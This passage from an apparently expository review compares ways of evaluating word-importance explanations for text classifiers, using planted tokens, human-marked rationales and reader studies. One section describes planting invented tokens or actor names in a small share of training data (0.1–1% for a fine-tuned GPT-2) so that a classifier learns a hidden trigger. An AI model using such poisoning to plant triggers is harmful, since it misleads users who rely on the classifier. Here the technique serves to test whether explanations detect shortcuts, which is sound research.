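Gardner and colleagues tested whether models rely on individual words by giving them inputs that were empty apart from one word. From words that occur at least 20 times, they chose the 50 with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each class. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the class was higher with the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was only 2.2 points. So the models had learned to associate individual words, including very ordinary ones, with particular classes. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a one-word input is highly unnatural and that the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

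Mor and colleagues kept the texts whole and added to them. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ten word from their probabilistic list, appended each sentence to every text with the opposite label, and measured how far accuracy fell. Then they replaced the listed word, or left it out, and measured again:

| Added sentence | Fall with the listed word | Fall with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
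| I was a bit *disappointed* / *unsatisfied* with this game's performance. | 32% | 2% |
| It is just a *small* / *usual* item. | 60% | 8% |
| This store contained *classic* / *board* games. | 52% | 0% |
| That game's theme is *love* / *animals*. | 44% | 6% |
| I bought *hand* / (no word) sanitizers. | 44% | 2% |
| People should *support* / *back* others more. | 62% | 1% |
| People shouldn't fret over this *crisis* / *situation*. | 62% | 2% |
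| The pandemic affected *crude* / (no word) oil prices. | 57% | 7% |

(The paper's caption calls the figures accuracies before and after the change, but the column heading and the text both describe drops.) The average drop is 52 per cent with the listed words and 3.5 per cent with the replacements. "Disappointed" and "unsatisfied" are the strongest test, because the two sentences mean nearly the same and the classifier must therefore be reacting to the particular word, not to the complaint. The same is true of "support" and "back". "Love" and "animals" are a weaker test, because they mean quite different things and even a classifier that responded only to meaning might react to them differently.

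Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand and tested no words from the rival lists, so the results show that these eight words strongly affect the classifier, but not that the probabilistic formula finds such words better than the square root does. The obvious missing test is a sentence containing "kumar". If accuracy hardly changed, the averaging formula's top words would look like noise, but if it fell by half, that would show that a rare name can matter to the classifier.

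In FRED, Lopardo and colleagues instead replace a word that expresses sentiment with one of the opposite sentiment, reasoning that changing "great" to "amazing" would probably make little difference. This shows whether the classifier responds to the sentiment expressed at that point in the text. For a suspicious token, it is more useful to know whether the classifier depends on that particular word, which can be tested by substituting a near-synonym. A token like "Posting" also has no opposite.

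### Planting the answer beforehand

Explanation methods often disagree about the same word. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which "eastwood" scores highest of all the tokens by gradient size, lowest by LIME, and in the middle by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to react to names can't tell from these scores whether it has.

To solve this, they trained a classifier whose decisive tokens they knew in advance. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels by a rule. In the simplest version, one invented token means class 0 and another means class 1. In the second version, these tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present. In the third version, both tokens are always present and their order determines the class. For the two harder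 rules, they also inserted single invented tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that an invented token alone did not reveal the label.

The altered texts made each training set 20 per cent larger. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all followed a rule, the classifiers trained with planted tokens were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while those trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the planted tokens alone decided the output for those texts.

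An explanation method should therefore put the planted tokens on top. Precision is the share of them that it finds when it may name only as many tokens as the rule uses. These are the results for IMDB film reviews, with BERT and an older type of network, the LSTM:

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
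|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

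The size of the gradient was the best choice for BERT across all three datasets, although some researchers dismiss it because it has no direction. Averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring their overall size made it perform very poorly, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, changing only the baseline moved precision on the one-token rule from 0.59 to 0.99. Comparisons between named methods, like Hou and Castanon's, may therefore depend as much on such settings as on the methods. A good result on the one-token rule was also a poor predictor of results on the harder rules.

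Each result comes from a single training run. The larger limitation for studying rare tokens is that the planted tokens were common. Enlarging the training set by 20 per cent meant that one text in six followed the rule.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested much rarer tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 24,862 short extracts from IMDB reviews, and replaced some actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With 72 such reviews, or 0.3 per cent of the training data, these were the effects on test reviews:

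| True class | Original name | Name tied to positive reviews | Name tied to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Swapping one name for another lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points when the name was associated with the wrong label. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. At 0.1 per cent, or about 25 reviews, the effect was still significant. At that frequency, accuracy fell by 4 per cent even when only 80 per cent of the reviews containing a name had the expected label.

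Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether explanation methods could distinguish a planted name from a random one in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the two better than Integrated Gradients. Their method finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between positions) whose output shifts the balance between the labels, and traces that output back to the tokens. When they switched those heads off, misleading names reduced accuracy by 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. However, the method may give a full stop a high score if the network has gathered information about the whole sentence there.

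*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends planted shortcuts because, unlike words marked by people, they provide a known answer about what the model relies on. A known answer also helps with interpreting failures. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which concerns scores for a model's internal features, notes that a result near zero could mean either that the method is unfaithful or that the test cannot detect faithfulness. Its proposed check uses pairs of sentences that differ by one deleted sentiment word. The original sentence must contain exactly one such word, because a second would preserve the sentiment after the deletion.

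### Filtering rare tokens or showing their counts

Filtering out rare tokens makes a list readable. A reader who wants only an overview of what the classifier treats as positive loses little, because a rare word can't explain many predictions.

The experiment with actors' names shows that a filter may remove tokens the classifier uses. A name in 25 reviews, 20 of them with the same label, has a z of 3.0 and would fail the corrected test for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, although the classifier had learned to use it. A minimum of 1 per cent of texts, like the one in *BiPETE*, would also remove the name found in 72 reviews. A token that is rare in the training data can become common later and do more harm. For example, if the actor stars in next year's most popular film, the name will be in thousands of reviews.

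Rarer features may still matter. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that adding an artificial pattern to one of 60,000 training images could make a network respond to the pattern significantly more than before. Text classifiers may behave differently, but this result makes it risky to assume that a network ignores a feature it has seen only once.

Showing counts beside the scores avoids some of this trade-off. In the earlier example with anchors, "great" would appear as "0.80 (80 of 100)" and "kumar" as "1.00 (1 of 1)", and few readers would take the name to be the stronger word. Gardner and colleagues' chart for SNLI does this for a whole vocabulary. It plots each word's count against the share of its occurrences that have a given label, and a curve marks where the link becomes statistically significant. For a classifier's word list, two counts are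 useful. The number of training texts that contain the token indicates how much the classifier could have learned about it, and the number of explained texts that contain it indicates how far to trust the score.

Counts can also be used to rank words, for example by the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for each word's average. With the Wilson interval, a standard formula, "great" gets 0.71, a word that is an anchor five times out of five gets 0.57, and "kumar" gets 0.21. Rare words move down the ranking but stay in it.

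Someone checking a classifier for faults could also list the rare, high-scoring tokens separately for testing. Inserting each of 50 such tokens into 1,000 texts, as Mor and colleagues did with their sentences, takes 50,000 runs of the classifier. Explaining 17 texts with LIME takes about as many, at 3,000 copies per text.

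## Comparing importance scores with words that people mark

Researchers have people mark the words that justify each text's label, then compare each explanation method's scores with the marks. This brings readers into the evaluation without a new study for every method. Researchers call the marked words highlights or rationales. *HateXplain* (2020) traces the idea to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who in 2007 had annotators highlight text that supported their labels and used the highlights to train a better sentiment classifier.

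### What annotators mark

Researchers still use highlighted film reviews from that work. The original annotators had not necessarily marked every reason, so for *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) hired two people to mark all the supporting phrases in part of the collection. If an annotator skips a good reason, an explanation that picks it scores no better than one that picks a bad reason.

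In e-SNLI, each item pairs a premise, such as "Two men on bicycles competing in a race.", with a hypothesis, such as "People are riding bikes." *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, describes the procedure. Annotators highlighted the words essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. They had to concentrate on parts of the premise that the hypothesis does not repeat. Other rules depended on the label:

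- If the hypothesis follows from the premise, they had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- If it contradicts the premise, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- If it does neither, they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that presents the dataset, notes that these rules helped to filter out incorrect written explanations. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls the highlights a side product and argues that they are not explanations in themselves. But the dataset's original paper, *e-SNLI* (2018), suggested using them to evaluate methods that explain a prediction by selecting words.

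The HateXplain collection has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and annotators marked the words behind their decisions. In a newer multilingual collection, *X-MuTeST* (2026), annotators leave every word of a non-hateful post unmarked, so no explanation can match human-marked words on those posts.

### Three scores for agreement

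The ten-token sentence "Kumar overacts a little but the ending is truly wonderful" is labelled positive. Suppose an explanation's three highest-scoring tokens are "Kumar", "truly" and "wonderful".

Token F1 combines precision (the share of selected tokens that the person marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the explanation selected):

token F1 = 2 × tokens both selected and marked / (tokens selected + tokens marked)

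Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 compares phrases. The IOU of two phrases is their Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided by tokens in either phrase). A selected phrase counts as a match if its IOU with a marked phrase is above 0.5, and the F1 score then counts matched phrases instead of tokens. The result can depend heavily on where the person started marking:

| | Person marks "the ending is truly wonderful" | Person marks "is truly wonderful" |
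|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Token recall | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| IOU of "truly wonderful" with the marked phrase | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| IOU F1 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the last column, one of the two selected phrases matches a marked phrase ("Kumar" does not), so precision is 1/2. The only marked phrase has a match, so recall is 1.

Both scores require choosing how many tokens to select, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not. It is calculated by lowering the cut-off one token at a time, recording precision and recall at each step, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. The area is 1 if every marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

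On this measure, a random order of tokens scores roughly the share of tokens that are marked if the text is long, and more if it is short. With two marked tokens out of ten, a random order averages about 0.37 under the usual way of calculating the area. In ERASER, random scores range from 0.014 for medical articles of several thousand tokens to 0.594 for short commonsense questions, so an area of 0.5 is far above chance for the medical articles but below chance for the commonsense questions.

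The scores can also rank the same two models in opposite orders, so reporting only one score can make either model look clearly better. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT classifiers on HateXplain's highlights as well as its labels. One version learned from majority-vote highlights, and the other from graded highlights, which record how many people marked each word. The graded version had the higher IOU F1 (0.498 versus 0.141), but the majority-vote version had the higher AUPRC (0.745 versus 0.435).

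Parola, Jahromi and colleagues, in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, propose a simpler alternative that needs no cut-off: the average importance score of the marked tokens and the average of the unmarked ones. On film reviews with BERT they report:

| Method | Marked tokens | Unmarked tokens | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parola and colleagues' better method | 0.735 | 0.341 | 0.394 | 2 |
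| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 | 0.553 | 19 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 | 0.301 | 28 |

Each method does best on one criterion. Parola and colleagues prefer their own method because it highlights whole phrases, as people tend to. But it also gives a lot of weight to words that nobody marked, and the averages depend on how each method scales its scores.

### Which methods agree best with people

ERASER brought seven collections with human highlights together and made these scores standard. DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring tokens on classifiers built from BERT and an LSTM. One was attention, the weight the network gives each position when it combines them into a summary of the text. The "deletion" columns give the average fall in the predicted class's probability in a deletion test, where higher is better:

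| Method | Film reviews: AUPRC | Film reviews: deletion | e-SNLI: AUPRC | e-SNLI: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, the method that agrees best with people does worst of the three on deletion, and the one that agrees least does best. On e-SNLI, the two measures rank the methods identically. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention may be plausible without being faithful. The film review results fit this, but the e-SNLI results show that agreement and faithfulness don't always diverge.

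*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that applies the three agreement scores to eight explanation methods on the film reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI. Its case study used the film reviews and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. SHAP agreed best with the human highlights, a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, and Integrated Gradients gave the most concise explanations. A separate study with 20 people asked about the software's usability, so the only evidence for the claim that SHAP matches human intuition is its agreement with the highlights.

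Single tokens may be the wrong unit for sentence pairs. If one sentence has a man playing guitar and the other has him playing banjo, the contradiction lies in the pair "guitar" and "banjo". *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer spans. It used SNLI and FEVER, a task in which a classifier checks a claim against evidence. The classifiers were BERT and BART, both small by current standards, because Shapley scores take a lot of computation.

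The table gives average precision, a version of AUPRC, as a percentage, for explanations based on Integrated Gradients. The figure for a random selection of the same kind is in brackets.

| Task and model | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 70.7 (76.3) | 73.2 (75.0) | 76.5 (77.0) |
| SNLI, BART | 70.4 (73.3) | 86.1 (75.3) | 82.8 (70.0) |
| FEVER, BERT | 61.1 (63.1) | 70.5 (65.9) | 72.2 (67.5) |
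| FEVER, BART | 57.6 (60.9) | 71.0 (68.1) | 70.2 (69.5) |

Sun and colleagues also tested versions based on attention and Shapley values, which makes 12 comparisons for each type of explanation. Span pairs scored higher than single tokens in all 12. Single tokens, the most widely used kind of explanation, scored below random selection in 10.

Part of the gap may come from the reference marks, since single tokens on SNLI seem to have been scored against the e-SNLI highlights, and pairs and spans against a separate set of annotations. High random scores also leave little room for improvement. Random selection of single tokens on SNLI scores 76 per cent here, but a random order on e-SNLI scores 0.357 in ERASER, so the two studies' figures are not comparable, even though both describe precision against human marks.

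The span explanations usually did worse than single tokens when the experimenters removed the selected words and checked whether the prediction changed. Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between agreement and this aspect of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the study, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that all need measuring.

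No method consistently performs best. Attention had the highest AUPRC in five of ERASER's seven collections, and SHAP was best in the EvalxNLP case study. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients was best on FEVER, and Shapley values did worst when the explanation had to match the pairs that people had linked.

### How far people agree with each other

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.71 for film reviews. These figures overstate agreement because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own marks.

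Only two people marked the film reviews, so the majority's words are presumably those that both marked. As one would then expect, an annotator's marks covered 99 per cent of the majority's words. But only 69 per cent of the words an annotator marked were in the majority, so about three in ten words that one person marked as reasons were not marked by the other.

Agreement is lower on hate speech. Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on a similar scale, of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain and 0.42 for the labels. In a Portuguese collection marked by two experts, the figures were 0.62 for the highlights and 0.75 for the labels. More guidance can raise agreement. The *X-MuTeST* annotators agreed more after extra training sessions and a second round of marking, but some of that gain may come from learning instructions that other readers will never see.

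The labels are sometimes doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that appeared to get 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts wrong. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of them problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. For such posts, an explanation gets a higher agreement score when it matches the words people marked to support a label that may be wrong.

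### Reasons for the label and reasons for the prediction

Annotators mark reasons for the label they consider correct, without seeing what the classifier did. This matters most when the classifier is wrong. Dhaini and colleagues show a review that their classifier got wrong, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". A person would probably mark "how not to make a movie" as the reason it is negative. If the classifier called the review positive because of "masterpiece", a faithful explanation would rank that word highest and get a low score for agreement with the person's marks.

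Leaving out wrong predictions does not remove the problem, because a classifier can be right for reasons that no annotator would give, such as the presence of the header word "Posting" or an actor's name. An explanation agrees less with people the more accurately it reports such a shortcut. In SNLI, words about animals and the outdoors occur much more often in pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot point out in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) that if attention reflects a classifier's use of this pattern, it should look implausible to anyone who doesn't know about the pattern.

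The marking rules also lower the scores of some explanations. In e-SNLI, annotators could not mark words in the premise when the hypothesis neither followed from it nor contradicted it. Any premise word in a classifier's explanation then counts as an error, even though the classifier has to compare the two sentences. The instructions also discouraged annotators from marking words that appear in both sentences, though a classifier may sensibly treat these as a sign that the hypothesis follows.

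### Whether explanations should agree with people

Schlegel and colleagues argue for adding human highlights to classification benchmarks. Developers improve whatever a benchmark measures, and benchmarks that measure only accuracy have led to classifiers that rely on accidental patterns. A classifier that must also match the human highlights is more likely to be right for good reasons. Highlighting takes little extra effort, since annotators already think about reasons when they choose a label, and researchers can then use the highlights to score any number of new methods.

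Schlegel and colleagues see comparing importance scores with words that people mark as a short-term measure. Overlap scores treat a different word with the same meaning as a complete miss, and they don't measure whether an explanation is useful. For example, someone might find the explanation of a misleading claim plausible and still share the claim.

A more serious objection is that an explanation method can score well by predicting what people will mark and ignoring the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues came close to building one. They scored each word in a sentence by its total similarity in meaning to the words of the other sentence, leaving out stopwords. The formula uses only the text and a standard table of word meanings. On e-SNLI pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human highlights. It matched the highlights better than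 the attention of an LSTM classifier did, because that attention fell mostly on punctuation and words like "the". (LSTMs have since given way to transformers, but the formula would give the same scores whatever the classifier.)

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the formula to evaluate explanations when people haven't marked the words. Explanations would then score higher for resembling the result of a calculation that doesn't depend on the classifier.

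Agreement with the words people mark is a better goal for classifiers than for explanation methods. If a method is known to be faithful, low agreement may indicate that the classifier is using a shortcut. Choosing the method that agrees best with people favours methods that hide shortcuts. When neither the classifier nor the method has been checked, low agreement could result from a problem with either.

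### What a ranking by rarity would score

Agreement with highlights handles rare words better than the automatic measures. A person marking a negative review would mark "unwatchable" even if it occurs nowhere else, and would have no reason to mark a misspelt name. Selecting the name lowers an explanation's precision, as selecting "Kumar" did in the example. By contrast, token overlap gives higher scores to lists of such names, and Mor and colleagues' deletion score gives almost no credit to either word.

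People mostly mark content words, which are rarer than function words. Nguyen et al. found that nouns, verbs and adjectives made up 73 per cent of the highlighted words in e-SNLI's test set. A method could therefore match the highlights better just by giving rare words higher scores. Ranking each text's tokens by IDF alone and scoring that ranking against the highlights would show how much agreement rarity can produce. DeYoung et al. and Sun et al. compare their methods with random selection, which is a weaker test.

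Annotators marked about 18 per cent of all words in e-SNLI, so a word picked at random has about an 18 per cent chance of being marked. If we assume that half of all words are content words (nouns, verbs or adjectives), a content word picked at random has a chance of roughly 26 per cent. IDF would do better than that only if people also prefer the rarer content words, and it would do worse if the rarest ones are names and other details that don't affect the label.

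The result would also depend on whether people mark words or phrases. Suppose the three rarest words in the ten-token sentence are "overacts", "Kumar" and "wonderful":

| Person marks | Token F1, three rarest words | Expected token F1, three random words |
|---|---|---|
| "truly wonderful" | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "the ending is truly wonderful" | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Marked phrases contain common words like "the" and "is", which IDF ranks last. An IDF ranking should therefore score higher on e-SNLI, where annotators marked individual words, than on the film reviews, where they marked phrases. It would also do badly on "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", because it would put "masterpiece" first and "not" near the bottom.

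If IDF alone matched the marked words nearly as well as SHAP or LIME did on a collection, those methods' agreement scores would be little evidence that they had identified the words the classifier relied on. One could also multiply a method's scores by IDF, as Hou and Castanon do for their class lists, and measure agreement again. Any improvement would come from the weighting alone.

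## Studies with readers: what they are asked and what was found

In a reader study, people see an explanation and have to use it, whereas annotators who mark words never see one. Participants guess what the classifier predicted, pick the better of two classifiers, sort words into classes or label a text. Most of these tasks have right and wrong answers, so they test more than whether people like how the highlights look. Most of the classifiers studied are small networks that transformers have since replaced, so the effects may be larger or smaller with current models.

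### Guessing the classifier's output

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) paid crowdworkers to guess a classifier's output from a text with highlighted words. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup messages about Christianity or atheism. The classifier, a simple neural network, was 83 per cent accurate on the reviews and 94 per cent accurate on the messages. Each text had 10 or 20 highlighted words, chosen using LIME, by removing one word at a time, using the gradient or at random. Five workers judged each item, and in total 445 workers gave 8,100 judgements on the reviews and 406 workers gave 7,200 on the messages. The instructions included wrong predictions, so workers knew they had to guess the output and not the true label.

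| Source of the highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 85% | 76% |
| Removing words | 87% | 74% |
| Gradient | 85% | 79% |

All the methods beat random highlights, by up to 35 points on the reviews. Nguyen did not test workers without highlights, so part of the gap may be due to random words distracting them. The misclassified texts are the most informative, because a worker who relies only on reading the text will guess wrong. When the classifier called a positive review negative, workers guessed correctly 36 per cent of the time with ten random words highlighted and 78 per cent with the ten words from the removal method.

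Still, a worker can sometimes get the answer from the highlighted words alone. Nguyen shows a negative review that the classifier labeled positive, with words such as "funniest" and "hilarious" in bold.

Nguyen also checked whether workers did better on explanations that do well in deletion tests. One test measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability over the first ten deletions. Its correlation with the share of correct guesses ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on the reviews, depending on whether the prediction was a true or false positive or negative, and from −0.16 to 0.34 on the messages. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but the lower ones are weak. Another test measured how many words had to go before the prediction changed. In a regression for the reviews, this measure, the classifier's confidence and the type of prediction together explained only 18 per cent of the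 variation in the workers' accuracy. (With five workers per explanation, that accuracy can take only six values, which would lower any correlation.)

Some explanations failed because they contained words that were statistically useful to the classifier but meant nothing to readers. For one review that the classifier wrongly called positive, the ten words from the removal method included "quentin", "clint", "hair" and "unhappy". The classifier had learned to associate the two names with positive reviews, and most workers guessed wrong. In a message from the atheism newsgroup, the highlights included "thanks", "seminary" and "proofs". These words are all more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and deleting a few such words changed the prediction, but workers didn't know that and guessed atheism. Nguyen suggests also showing the evidence against the prediction, or how each word is distributed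 between the classes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests in which the explanation cannot give away the answer. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers in 39 test sessions. Some sessions used an LSTM that classified sentences from film reviews, and others used a network that predicted income from tables of personal data.

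In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output for new ones. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and guessed the same new ones again. Right and wrong predictions were equally common, so always guessing the true label would score only 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an example, the model's prediction and an altered copy of the example, and guessed the model's output for the copy. The student did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

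On film reviews, students were right 63 per cent of the time before they saw any explanations. The table gives the change afterwards, in percentage points, and the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 when students rated whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did":

| Explanation | Change in correct guesses | 95% interval | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
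| Anchors | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| Most similar stored example (prototype) | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
| Smallest edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

No method clearly helped on text, but the intervals are so wide that a 10-point gain remains possible for any of them. On the income data, LIME added 11 points (p = 0.014). This was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and it would not meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005.

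Nguyen's highlights may have looked much more useful because they appeared on the same text whose output the worker had to guess. The studies also differ in their participants and baselines. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students could not look back at the explained examples, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

People rated LIME's explanations highest on text, but these explanations produced one of the smallest gains in how well people predicted the classifier's output. Across 640 answers, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense may therefore be a poor test of whether it helps them predict the classifier.

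One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how a single important word can fail to help readers. The classifier called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered copy called the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". It did not contain "bittersweet", so the anchor had no bearing on it. After the students had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

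### Choosing the better classifier

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations expose a poor classifier before it causes trouble. They asked people to compare explanations from two classifiers and choose the one that would work better on new data. In another experiment, participants tried to improve the classifier by deleting irrelevant words they saw in the explanations.

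Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested nine ways of choosing evidence, including two random ones. They trained convolutional networks, which look for short phrases, on Amazon reviews and on abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. For each collection they trained a good classifier and a deliberately poor one, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81 for the reviews and 0.94 and 0.85 for the abstracts. Across the three tasks, 367 crowdworkers judged the reviews, with three workers per question, and 121 people with a relevant degree or in postgraduate study judged the abstracts.

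Participants saw a text on which both classifiers agreed, with up to three pieces of evidence highlighted for each, and chose the more reasonable classifier. A correct choice scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong choices scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0.

The results were poor. On the reviews, the best method averaged 0.07 and random words 0.02, a difference that was not significant, and the workers hardly agreed with each other. On the abstracts, the best overall score was 0.12, from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that highlights phrases. LRP passes the output score back through the network to the words. The phrase version scored 0.24 on texts both classifiers got right and −0.01 on texts both got wrong.

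The number and position of the highlights affected participants' choices, as well as the quality of the words. When two explanations were about equally sensible, participants preferred the one with more highlights. This probably hurt a method based on decision trees, which tended to give fewer highlights for the better classifier. Some participants also marked down highlights that ran across the end of a sentence, such as "algorithm. In this".

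A single text gives readers little evidence for this decision. A reader who sees "Posting" at the top of one explanation may attribute it to chance, but would be more suspicious after seeing it at the top of five. Developers who use this test should therefore show readers several explanations per classifier.

### Sorting words into classes

Readers can also judge the words without the text. In another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, participants saw only the top three pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class. The scoring was the same, except that the correct answer was the class the classifier had predicted, even if it was wrong.

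| Evidence | Reviews, classifier right | Reviews, classifier wrong | Abstracts, classifier right | Abstracts, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM, phrases | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LRP, words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

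LIME did best overall, and three of its words were usually enough to convey the predicted class. But they conveyed it almost as well when the prediction was wrong, so they could lead a reader to trust a wrong prediction. On the abstracts, random phrases did slightly better overall than the top-scoring words from LRP, probably because almost any phrase from a physics abstract is recognizable as physics.

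The closest test of a class word list comes from Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*. They trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on 178 Swedish news articles, half labelled Politics and half Social Issues, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. They scored words by removing them one at a time, averaged the scores over the articles and took the top 14 words for each class. In a web survey, 24 adults chose which class each word fit better. The adults were recruited from a Facebook group for people who consider themselves particularly gifted, so they are a poor sample of ordinary readers.

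| Word | On the list for | Respondents who chose that class |
|---|---|---|
| Parti (party) | Politics | 100% |
| Valet (the election) | Politics | 96% |
| Japan | Politics | 32% |
| Användas (to be used) | Politics | 20% |
| Ljus (light) | Politics | 16% |
| Bo (live) | Social Issues | 84% |
| Omkring (around) | Social Issues | 80% |
| Varje (each) | Social Issues | 64% |
| Nationella (national) | Social Issues | 40% |

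For 22 of the 28 words, most respondents chose the same class as the list. The published percentages average 68 for Politics and 65 for Social Issues, although the paper gives the second average as 70. Random guessing would average 50 per cent. The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which fits 25 respondents better than 24.

The figure for Social Issues probably makes the list seem more informative than it is. A respondent who has to put "around" or "each" in one of two classes will tend to choose the vaguer one. "Around" therefore counts as a success at 80 per cent, although it is uninformative about social issues, and "light" looks like a bad error on the Politics list, although it is equally uninformative. A "neither" option would separate such words from real successes and errors. The study also needed a comparison list based on word counts alone, for the same reason as Hou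 and Castanon's word clouds did.

Löfström and colleagues had already removed words that occurred in fewer than three articles, but "Japan" and "light" were still on the list. They attribute this to the small collection, which had many times more words than articles, and expect such words to matter less with more data.

Word intrusion, a task Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 in research on topic models, avoids the forced choice. People see a topic's top words mixed with one word that does not belong, and try to spot the intruder. With five top words and one intruder, random guessing succeeds one time in six. Neither Löfström and colleagues nor Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used this task, but it would be easy to adapt to class word lists.

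Suppose the words are "great", "love", "best", "perfect" and "kumar", and the intruder is "broke". If six of ten readers pick "broke" and four pick "kumar", the list scores 0.6, and we can tell from the wrong answers that "kumar" is the one-off token.

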